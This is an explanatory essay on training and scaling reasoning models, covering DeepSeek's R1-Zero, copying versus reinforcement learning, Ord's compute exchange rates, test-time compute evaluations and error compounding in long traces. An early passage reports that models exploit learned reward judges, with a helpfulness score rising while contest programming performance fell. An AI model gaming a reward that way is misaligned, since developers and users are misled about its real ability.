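R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-AI used a short template to prompt it to write its reasoning and then its answer. The reward was the sum of a score for a correct answer and a score for following this format. DeepSeek-AI avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning, because models in long training runs learn to exploit such judges. It saw this happen elsewhere in the project, when the model's score on a learned measure of helpfulness kept rising while its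 performance on programming contests fell.

Each update used 16 traces for each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million traces over 10,400 updates. The run took 512 GPUs about 198 hours. DeepSeek-AI puts the rental cost at $202,000, excluding the cost of the base model.

On the 2024 AIME, accuracy with one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and voting over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The pretraining data may have included reworded versions of some of these problems, since DeepSeek-AI's filter only caught matching sequences of words. But R1, the finished model that followed, solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, which was held after its training, so memorised answers can't explain most of the improvement.

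The traces also grew steadily longer, to thousands of tokens, although length was not part of the reward. One would expect this if longer attempts succeeded more often, because the update then strengthens whatever makes a trace long.

The model also began to recheck its work. DeepSeek-AI counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "retry", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and restarted the derivation.

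The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after 8,000. DeepSeek-AI presents this as a sign of the model's own development. But at update 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum trace length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The higher limit probably contributed to the late surge in "wait". The model may also have already learned to re-check its work from its pretraining text, which DeepSeek-AI acknowledges contained a good deal of written reasoning.

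R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For R1, DeepSeek-AI first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable, conversational traces and then applied reinforcement learning, adding a reward for staying in one language. The language reward slightly reduced performance on programming problems.

### Copied traces and discovered ones

The main alternative to RLVR is to have people or a stronger model write the traces and train the model to predict them. This needs no answer checker during training, and it can teach a method the model would never have found by chance. But DeepSeek-AI argues that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and verification, and that a model trained to copy them will not find better ways to reason.

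ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* described long traces as always the product of fine-tuning on human reasoning. R1-Zero is a counterexample. Most of R1's development stages did include copying, though, and DeepSeek-AI's scores show how much it can achieve:

| Starting model | Further training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Reinforcement learning only (R1-Zero) | 77.9% |
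| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Copying thousands of readable traces | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Copying those traces, then reinforcement learning | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Copying 800,000 examples | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Copying the same 800,000 examples | 72.6% |

About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples were reasoning traces that an earlier version of R1 had written after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI kept only the correct ones. Training the base model to copy these traces brought it to the level of R1-Zero, and the smaller Qwen model improved far more from copying them than from over 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning. Good traces are evidently easy to learn from once some model has produced them. DeepSeek-AI concludes that copying is economical, but that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models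 and more reinforcement learning.

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches mathematically. Both learners start from the same pretrained model. The "verifier-free" learner is trained on n correct traces from an expert, without rewards. The "verifier-based" learner is trained on n traces from the pretrained model, each with a reward, and has no expert traces.

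The reward in this analysis measures speed as well as correctness. Each token receives a reward of 0 until the solution appears and 1 from then on, up to a budget of H tokens. If H is 1,000, a trace that reaches the solution at token 300 gets a total reward of about 700.

By the theorem, the verifier-free learner falls short of the expert in the worst case by at least a constant multiple of H/√n. The verifier-based learner falls short by at most a constant multiple of H/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the training data n grows in proportion to the token budget H, the verifier-free shortfall grows as √H while the verifier-based shortfall stays constant. Quadrupling both the budget and the data then doubles the gap between them.

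This result depends on two properties of the pretrained model:

- **Heterogeneity:** its traces must vary widely in how quickly they reach the answer. A learner that only sees correct traces cannot tell which ones are efficient, so it spends its data imitating them all.
- **Anti-concentration:** it must have a reasonable chance of writing a trace that does clearly better than its own average, since rewards can only pick out what the model already produces. When Setlur and colleagues tested this on MATH, about a quarter of the correct traces were good enough.

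Setlur and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on a toy task in which a small model had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens. As the budget grew, reinforcement learning stayed close to the expert's performance, while copying fell behind. On MATH, they used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning took too much compute at long budgets, so the verifier-based method instead sampled many solutions and used a trained verifier to choose one. The verifier-free method learned from traces that joined several wrong solutions to a correct one.

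Models trained to copy reasoning traces needed about eight times as many test-time tokens, or more than six times as much training data, to match the accuracy of sampling with a verifier. Sampling with a verifier also beat s1, a model trained to copy traces from Google's Gemini, when both used the same number of tokens. But copying did about two percentage points better on problems where the traces varied little.

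In the MATH experiments, the verifier-based method uses many short attempts and the copying method uses one long trace, so the methods differ in both their use of a verifier and the number and length of their attempts. The results are good evidence for using a verifier at some stage, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning trains a model to write better long traces.

DeepSeek-AI's result with Qwen doesn't contradict the theorem, which only covers experts that behave fairly similarly to the pretrained model. R1 was much larger and stronger than Qwen2.5-32B, and its traces had already passed a check for correctness. Copying can work better when another model has already found the correct solutions.

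### About one bit per trace

Copying also provides feedback on every token, whereas RLVR gives one verdict on a whole trace. The philosopher Toby Ord examines the consequences in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He measures feedback in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

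In pretraining, the next token can provide at most about 16 bits of information. A model that has already learned a lot can predict much of this, so Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits per token for most of training. As a rough check, he notes that GPT-4 had around 10¹² parameters, which could store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and learned from around 10¹³ tokens, which gives about 3 bits per token.

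A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per trace, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average is about 0.08 bits, since failure is nearly certain in advance. Even the one-bit maximum is only 0.0001 bits per token for a trace of 10,000 tokens, and a millionth of a bit per token for a trace of a million.

Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of computation than pretraining. At 3 bits per pretraining token, that range corresponds to traces of roughly 300 to 300,000 tokens. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that generating a trace takes much more hardware time than processing an existing text of the same length, because the hardware spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

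Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may not absorb everything in either kind of training. He adds that partial credit could provide more than one bit, and that bits differ in value, because whether a model succeeds at a task always matters for that task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment hardly matters.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 5.3 million traces, which gave it at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were correct, less than a megabyte. By Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, its base model had received about 44 trillion bits in pretraining, over eight million times as many. Yet the reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME score fivefold. That is too little information to have taught the model much mathematics from scratch, but it could have been enough to strengthen useful habits the model already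 showed occasionally.

In a later essay, *How well does RL scale*, Ord takes a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute to be worth about a 1,000-fold increase in test-time compute. He estimates from OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 that reinforcement learning compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as test-time compute for the same gain. Matching the 100-fold pretraining increase between GPT generations would then take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

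Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replies that these charts are weak evidence because they show few data points and the compute axis of the o1 chart has no numbers. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study, at a much smaller scale than o1, a newer method improved more than twice as much as GRPO when compute was multiplied by the same factor.

The information argument also does not show by itself that reinforcement learning improves slowly as compute is multiplied. A constant 10,000-fold loss would make reinforcement learning inefficient at every stage, but multiplying compute by the same factor would still bring the same gain each time. Returns would get worse only if the loss kept growing, as it may when models move on to harder tasks with longer traces.

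Ord thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills deeply, while pretraining teaches an enormous range of subjects. He expects models to show fewer surprising new abilities outside the areas that developers train. R1-Zero, which was trained on maths, code and similar problems, provides mixed evidence. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, compared with 58.6% for the base model. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, its score rose from the base model's 20.1% to 30.3%, although nobody had trained it on such questions.

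### Training a model to think more or less

Reasoning models write longer traces for harder problems, even without a setting for length. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens for the easiest and more than 18,000 for the hardest. DeepSeek-AI suggested that the difference could grow if training dealt with token budgets explicitly.

Users of current models can usually choose an effort level. According to Raschka, the GPT-5.6 family that OpenAI released in July 2026 has three sizes, each with about five or six effort settings. The Ultra setting uses roughly the same effort as Max but divides the work among four subagents, so it also uses parallel computation.

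Software can enforce a reasoning budget from outside the model, as Mirtaheri and colleagues did by inserting "wait" and cutting traces off. A developer can also train the model to follow a length setting by putting the setting in the prompt and subtracting a matching length penalty from the reward. Setlur and colleagues note that many practical methods encourage short solutions by using such a penalty or by changing training conditions on a schedule.

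The earlier group of eight attempts had correct traces of 2,000 and 10,000 tokens and six wrong ones of 5,000 tokens each. If the length penalty at a low-effort setting is 0.05 per thousand tokens, the advantages of the correct traces are about +2.16 for the short one and +1.21 for the long one, so training favours the short one. If the penalty at a high-effort setting is 0.002 per thousand tokens, the advantages are about +1.75 and +1.71, and length hardly matters. The same network trains under both settings and can learn to write shorter or longer traces depending on the prompt.

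Under this token penalty, another thousand tokens are worth writing at the low setting only if they raise the chance of success by more than five percentage points, while at the high setting an increase of 0.2 points is enough.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, a tiny length penalty can push the model towards shorter traces as strongly as a large one. This happens when all eight attempts are correct, since their rewards then differ only by the length penalty and the division cancels out its size. A developer who wants long, careful checking at the high-effort setting has to leave the penalty out of such groups or change the formula.

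Fine-tuning examples can also teach a model when to skip reasoning. In R1's data, simple messages such as "hello" came with a reply but no reasoning trace.

Trained models do not always keep to their thinking budgets. In 2025 tests, ARC Prize found that Gemini followed its budgets only loosely, while Claude kept closer to them.

Developers can also shorten traces at every effort setting. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens at high effort to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 reached that score at low effort with about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token. It was also a different model, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop in tokens came from training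 the model to be brief.

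## How much capability extra computation buys

Developers can improve a model's answers by pretraining it for longer, doing more reinforcement learning, or letting it compute for longer on each question. Training compute is used once, while test-time compute is used again for every answer. Estimates of how much of one can substitute for another are rough, and researchers disagree about what they imply.

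### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

OpenAI's 2024 chart of o1's accuracy against test-time compute is close to a straight line. Accuracy on AIME problems rises from about 20% to about 80% as compute grows 100-fold. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, the line means

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute),

where b is about 30 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points, so ten more points require 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times as much compute.

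Suppose it costs $1 per question to reach 20%. Then 30% costs $2.15, 70% costs $46 and 80% costs $100. Going from 20% to 30% adds $1.15 per question, while going from 70% to 80% adds $54. On a linear cost axis, the same curve would rise steeply at first and then look almost flat.

The line must eventually flatten, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord describes it as the middle of an S-shaped curve. He adds that an exponential rise in computation is typical of brute force, and that repeated sampling produces similar lines. He guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force, but the chart couldn't show whether it was.

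Two models can be compared fairly only where their curves cover the same range of compute. When OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, it reported that o3 scored 88% on the ARC-AGI puzzles and o1 scored 32%. But according to Forethought's essay, the best o3 setting used more than 1,000 times as much compute as o1's lowest setting. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for about $3. OpenAI had also fine-tuned o3 for this benchmark. The two scores are therefore weak evidence of how much better o3 was at equal cost.

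Ord would be more impressed by a steeper line or a higher ceiling than by a curve that shifts left. A shift left reduces the compute needed for every score by the same factor. With a line twice as steep, an improvement that used to take 100 times as much compute takes ten times as much. On a set of machine-learning research tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, people's scores rose more steeply with extra time than those of any language model tested in 2024.

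### A smaller model with more time, or a larger model

In 2024, Snell and colleagues asked whether a developer should spend a fixed amount of computation on a larger model or on longer answers from a smaller one. The smaller model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, either revised its answers repeatedly or searched with the help of a trained verifier. The larger model had about 14 times as many parameters and answered once. *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026) describes when each option was better.

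The comparison counts the computation for both pretraining and answering. Let both models pretrain on P tokens, and let the larger one write A tokens in total over its period of use. With 6N operations per token of training and 2N per token of output, the larger model needs 14 × (6NP + 2NA) operations. The smaller one needs only 6NP for pretraining. If it spends everything it saves on answers, it can write k times as many tokens as the larger model, where

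k = 14 + 39 × P/A.

When a model writes a tenth as many tokens as it was pretrained on, k is about 400. It falls to 53 when the two counts are equal, and to 18 when the model writes ten times as many tokens as it was pretrained on. So the more people use a model, the less computation per token a developer saves by keeping it small.

In Snell's results, extra test-time compute was generally a better choice than a larger model for easier questions, or when the number of tokens generated in answers (A) was much smaller than the number used in pretraining (P). The larger model did better on harder questions and under heavy use. These experiments predate models trained by reinforcement learning to write long traces, so the boundary between easier and harder questions has probably moved. Heavy use still limits how many extra tokens the smaller model can generate for the same total computation.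 If a developer spends as much computation on answers as on pretraining, then A = 3P, and the smaller model can generate 27 times as many tokens per answer as the larger one.

Snell also found that adapting the method to each question's difficulty could match simple best-of-N sampling with as little as a quarter of the test-time compute. The model did best on easy questions when it revised one answer in sequence, while hard questions needed a mixture of revision and fresh attempts.

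Snell discusses two problems that counting operations leaves out. Longer answers make users wait, and a model that starts every question from scratch repeats work when several questions concern the same material. He proposes "sleep-time compute", in which the model works through the material before a question arrives. This helps most when many questions share one document and the model can predict what people will ask.

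### Ord's exchange rates

In the o1 announcement's chart for reinforcement learning, a 100-fold increase in compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope of the test-time chart. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that going from 20% to 80% would therefore take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times as much test-time compute. In general, for the same gain in accuracy, the multiple of reinforcement learning compute needed is the square of the multiple of test-time compute.

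Ord combines this with his 100-to-1,000 rate between pretraining and test-time compute, which rests partly on a board-game experiment by Andy Jones. Together they give a set of exchange rates:

| Improvement | Pretraining | Test-time compute | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT generation | 100× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| 20% to 80% on AIME | about 22× | 100× | 10,000× |
| The same scores with a third of the tokens | about 2× | 3× | 10× |

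The pretraining figures in the last two rows assume that the 100-to-1,000 relationship also holds, in proportion, for smaller gains.

Ord checks the rate for reinforcement learning in several ways. In a later OpenAI chart covering the training of o1 and then o3, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matches its scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 likewise matches o3 with about a third of the tokens, but this is weaker support because OpenAI has not disclosed how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had, and Ord infers a tenfold increase from the pattern he is trying to confirm.

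He also argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making longer traces useful. Anthropic probably built Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, from Sonnet 3.6. With traces of equal length, Sonnet 3.7 was only a little better than Sonnet 3.6. Most of its improvement came from traces about 30 times as long, which users pay for each time they use the model.

Early on, developers did so little reinforcement learning that scaling it up added little to total training compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only about 9% to the total and saves two-thirds of the tokens at a given score. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5, from 2 times the pretraining compute to 11 times.

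Instead of doing more reinforcement learning, a developer can let every answer run about three times as long. Which option takes less compute depends on how much people use the model. If T is the training compute so far and D is the compute spent on running the model, more reinforcement learning takes an extra 4.5T, and longer answers take an extra 2.2D. Reinforcement learning therefore takes less compute when D is more than about twice T. For the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, D would have to be more than 20 times T. This fits Ord's expectation, in November 2025, of perhaps one or two more jumps before reinforcement learning stopped producing gains for relatively little compute.

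A jump the size of a GPT generation looked infeasible by this route. Ord calculated that it would require replacing every chip in xAI's 200,000-chip data centre with five new data centres of that size, and running them on five years of the world's electricity production. He concluded that most further gains from reasoning would require longer traces and higher running costs. In his view, longer traces give a model more time without making it more intelligent.

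### Falling prices and larger tasks

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls very roughly by a factor of five to ten per year. Costs fall because developers train smaller models to imitate the traces of larger ones, models learn to reason in fewer tokens, and hardware and software improve. At the fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. Across the whole range, an answer that uses 100 times as much test-time compute would take two to three years to become as cheap as the shorter answer it replaced originally was.

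Epoch AI has doubts about its own estimate. Small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work, so prices for real tasks may fall more slowly. The decline may also slow once models become too small to be generally capable. Users who want the newest ability as soon as it exists would still face the high costs that Ord describes, even if each task soon became affordable.

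Epoch AI agrees with Ord that, for tasks a model can already solve, extra test-time compute often seems more efficient than extra reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also complains that the data are thin. A later version of the o1 chart, which Ord reproduces, partly addresses this complaint because it has relative numbers on the axis, which confirm the 100-fold range. The chart doesn't show how much the slope has improved since then through better algorithms and training tasks.

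The exchange rates also apply only if a weaker model can reach the same score by computing for longer. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible that no amount of test-time compute would have allowed before. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that scores level off past a certain number of tokens, and that models trained with more compute score higher at any given amount of inference.

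Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that models now use more computation per task partly because people give them larger tasks. Suppose a model uses $2 of compute on a job that takes a person an hour and costs $50. A better model then uses $20 of compute on a ten-hour job that would cost $500. Test-time compute has risen tenfold but is still 4% of the human cost, so cost does not prevent developers from repeating the improvement. If the model instead needed $20 of compute to succeed at the original one-hour job, it would cost 40% as much as the person, and another tenfold increase would make it more expensive than the person.

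Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind. The gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad was probably an exception, since models used much more computation there relative to human effort. The charts in the post use invented data to illustrate the distinction, so they aren't evidence for this claim. One test is whether the cost of a model's work doubles faster than the length of the tasks it can complete, which would mean that models' cost advantage over people is shrinking.

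### Scores at several budgets

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, the month OpenAI announced o1. Claude Fable 5.2 rose above that trend in November 2026 with a record score of 174, so the best models were still improving quickly a year after Ord's paper. But the index gives each model a single score, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from longer answers. Recent gains in pretraining probably contributed too.

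Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, made the general case against single scores in a talk at the 2026 ICML conference. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argues that single scores hide trends in both capability and safety, and proposes that evaluators publish curves of performance against compute. Suppose one model scores 40% with 100,000 tokens and gains 10 points per tenfold increase, while another scores 30% and gains 20 points. The first scores higher at 100,000 tokens, but at ten million it scores 60% and the second scores 70%. Brown also wants developers to account for high-compute use in their preparedness frameworks, the policies that set out when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

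METR (2026) describes the usual alternatives. An evaluator can compare models at a fixed level of spending, which works well if scores level off early. It can also report each model's score at the point where further spending brings little improvement. Neither method works well if scores are still rising at the largest budget the evaluator can afford.

The UK AI Security Institute measured such curves over a wide range in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It gave six models, ranging from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, up to 30 million tokens per attempt. This total includes tokens the model read as well as those it wrote. Each call allowed at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning. When the record of an attempt grew too long, software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. Models could use tools on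 the mathematics and software tasks, and could submit an answer many times.

The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget to the largest one tested. The last column shows this gain divided by the logarithm of the increase in budget, so that the benchmarks can be compared.

| Benchmark | Budget in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
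| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues say that both software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, have little headroom beyond their usual budgets. But TerminalBench's budget grew by a factor of only 1.4. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget is close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at ten million tokens. More tokens produced almost no improvement on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench.

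These slopes are all well below the 30 points per tenfold increase in the o1 chart. The benchmarks are different, and some of the curves may already be past their steep middle part, but the comparison shows that it would be unwise to generalize from o1's slope on contest mathematics.

The scores also somewhat overstate the models' ability, because an attempt counted as solved if any of its submissions was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each submission was right and 8.3 points when it wasn't. Models also often didn't use all of a larger budget. Software stopped an attempt when the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, and on every benchmark this ended more attempts than running out of tokens did.

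Newer models generally started solving tasks at smaller token budgets than older models and reached higher scores at large ones, so longer traces can't be the only source of recent progress. On four of six benchmarks, newer models also used fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve. Some of this is the leftward shift that Ord's exchange rates predict. But a leftward shift can't raise the maximum score, and on FrontierMath most later models kept improving while Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early.

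The FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems, and newer models may have seen some of them in training. Successive models also differ in pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the study can't show which of the two raised the ceiling.

Results on security tasks lend some support to Brown's argument about safety. On 71 exercises that require a model to break into a system and retrieve hidden text, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at a small fraction of that budget would have underestimated what a well-funded attacker could do with these models.

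### One long attempt or ten shorter ones

The same study compared a single attempt using the whole budget with ten independent attempts using a tenth of it each, assuming that a successful attempt could always be identified. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts raised the score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, they raised it only from 63% to 65%, and only when the total budget was close to ten million tokens. With smaller budgets, each attempt was too short to make progress.

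Splitting the budget into short attempts helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. So on difficult mathematics, newer models seem to gain more from continuing a line of work than from starting again.

A long attempt in this study involves more than a single reasoning trace. The model runs programs, reads their output, summarises its progress and sometimes receives feedback on an answer. The work is serial because each step can depend on earlier ones, but some of the new information comes from outside the model.

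Systems that run many agents at once can divide a problem among the agents and pass results between them, so their total compute may be thousands of times that of any one trace. A result from such a system therefore doesn't show what a single trace of reasonable length can achieve. This distinction matters for OpenAI's results in mathematics because most of them came from one agent working alone.

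### The mathematics results of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents new results that an internal version of its Astra model produced on ten open problems. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, or about $200 per problem, although Willison (2026) read the figure as $2,000 for each problem. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them.

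A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* introduced 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts cover the 372 open problems that the model solved or advanced, out of about 4,000 it tried. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

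Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, as fully solved and says it solved special cases of another 27%. AI models ranked 90 of the problems among the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples. Trying many cases can sometimes produce a counterexample, but a general proof has to cover every case, so a large search for counterexamples can't explain the release.

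OpenAI disclosed that a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation on average. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this amounts to 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. They point out that this budget is too small for the swarms of 10,000 agents used in some earlier work. At least one result, a 199-page paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, departed from the standard procedure and presumably took far more than three hours.

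The average covers only the problems on which the model succeeded. If each of the other 3,600 or so attempts used as much compute, OpenAI paid for nearly eleven attempts per result, which raises the cost of a result to between about $1,100 and $11,000. Even $11,000 is low for an advance on a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve. By Redwood Research's measure, these results cost a small fraction of what it would have cost to have people do the work, so in this field at least, the cost of inference had not yet become the obstacle that Ord feared.

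They are also the most favourable kind of task, because developers can train a model on proofs that a computer can check. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the model's architecture or training, or about whether it had worked back and forth with the proof checker Lean. He thought the system might be a step towards general intelligence, or might exploit Lean and synthetic data in a way that is useless outside mathematics. Marcus also wrote that the failure rate was unknown, but the figure of about 4,000 problems implies a rate of roughly 91%.

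"A single agent" can write one continuous trace, or it can start several attempts, run programs and check drafts before it returns a paper. OpenAI released its prompts and a condensed account of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how much of the three hours went into one serial line of reasoning.

OpenAI also didn't publish a curve of problems solved against computation time. The release gives one average budget for one model. It doesn't report how many problems the same model would solve in twenty minutes or thirty hours, or how many an older model would solve in three hours. The release is strong evidence of what a reasoning model can do with a few hours of computation, but it can't show how much of that ability came from the extra time and how much from better training.

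## Where longer reasoning stops helping

If each step of a trace is right 99% of the time and every step has to be right, a 100-step trace succeeds only 37% of the time. Yann LeCun (2024) has used this arithmetic as a general argument against models that write one token at a time. He treats the correct answers as a small part of the tree of all possible token sequences. If each token has a probability e of leaving that part, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. In slides for a Harvard talk, he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

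The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later step can repair an error. A version of the slide from a New York University seminar, quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, states the first assumption: "assuming independence of errors". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether these assumptions hold for real systems.

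### Repairing mistakes

If a model makes an error in 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine in ten of those errors, 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and a 100-step trace succeeds about 90% of the time.

| Steps | No repair | Nine errors in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Repairing nine in ten errors lets the model work about ten times as long with the same reliability, but its chance of success still falls exponentially with length. Longer problems therefore require more thorough checking. A second check that caught nine in ten of the errors missed by the first would allow another tenfold increase in length, but in practice a model that has overlooked a mistake once may well overlook it again.

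*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula: an improvement that looks negligible on a test of single steps can make much longer tasks possible. A model that doesn't repair its errors and has step accuracy p can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with a success rate of s. For a success rate of 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

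Sinha and colleagues then tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Without a reasoning trace, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of the runs.

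Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes there were, the worse the model did on turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect on that turn when the earlier answers had no errors, but they too got worse when errors were added. LeCun's assumption that errors are independent was therefore too optimistic for models without reasoning traces, since earlier mistakes made later ones more likely.

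When Qwen3 models wrote a reasoning trace on every turn, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even if all their earlier answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing a pattern. But the conversation history also left out their earlier traces, so they worked on each turn afresh. The experiment doesn't show whether a mistake early in a trace harms the rest of that trace.

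Traces also let models do much more in a single turn. At 80% accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 could add up only a few words without a trace, while R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5 left an uncorrected error in about one step in 10,000. One false step can also invalidate a mathematical proof, yet OpenAI's model fully solved more than 200 open problems in October 2026. Errors compound, but better models and better checking have repeatedly extended the length at which this becomes a serious problem.

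### Larger problems

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measured how success falls as problems grow. It tested five of the smaller models (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) that DeepSeek-AI had trained to copy R1's traces. The models had to add up a list of numbers, check whether brackets were properly nested, decide whether a string contained an even number of ones, or find the item at a given position in a list. Each task came in 12 sizes, from 2 to 500 items, with 100 random problems per size. The models could write up to 75,000 tokens.

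The researchers fitted the curve

success rate = floor + (start − floor) × exp(−n/ν),

where n is the number of items, "start" is the success rate on the smallest possible problem and "floor" is the rate that remains on very large ones. A larger ν means a slower decline. For addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If the floor is zero, each extra number in the list reduced the smallest model's chance of success by about 3.7% and the largest model's by about 0.3%. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6.

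Compounding errors would produce a curve of this shape. But the researchers chose an exponential curve in advance and found a good fit, so the decline could have other causes. The models had also learned by copying, without reinforcement learning of their own, and may be worse than other reasoning models at catching mistakes.

Larger models didn't need fewer tokens to reach a correct answer. When the task was to find an item in a list, doubling the list's length multiplied the number of tokens by 1.4 to 1.5, whatever the size of the model.

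### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported a much sharper decline and set off a long dispute. The Apple researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R1, o3-mini and other models on four puzzles, using a program to check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there.

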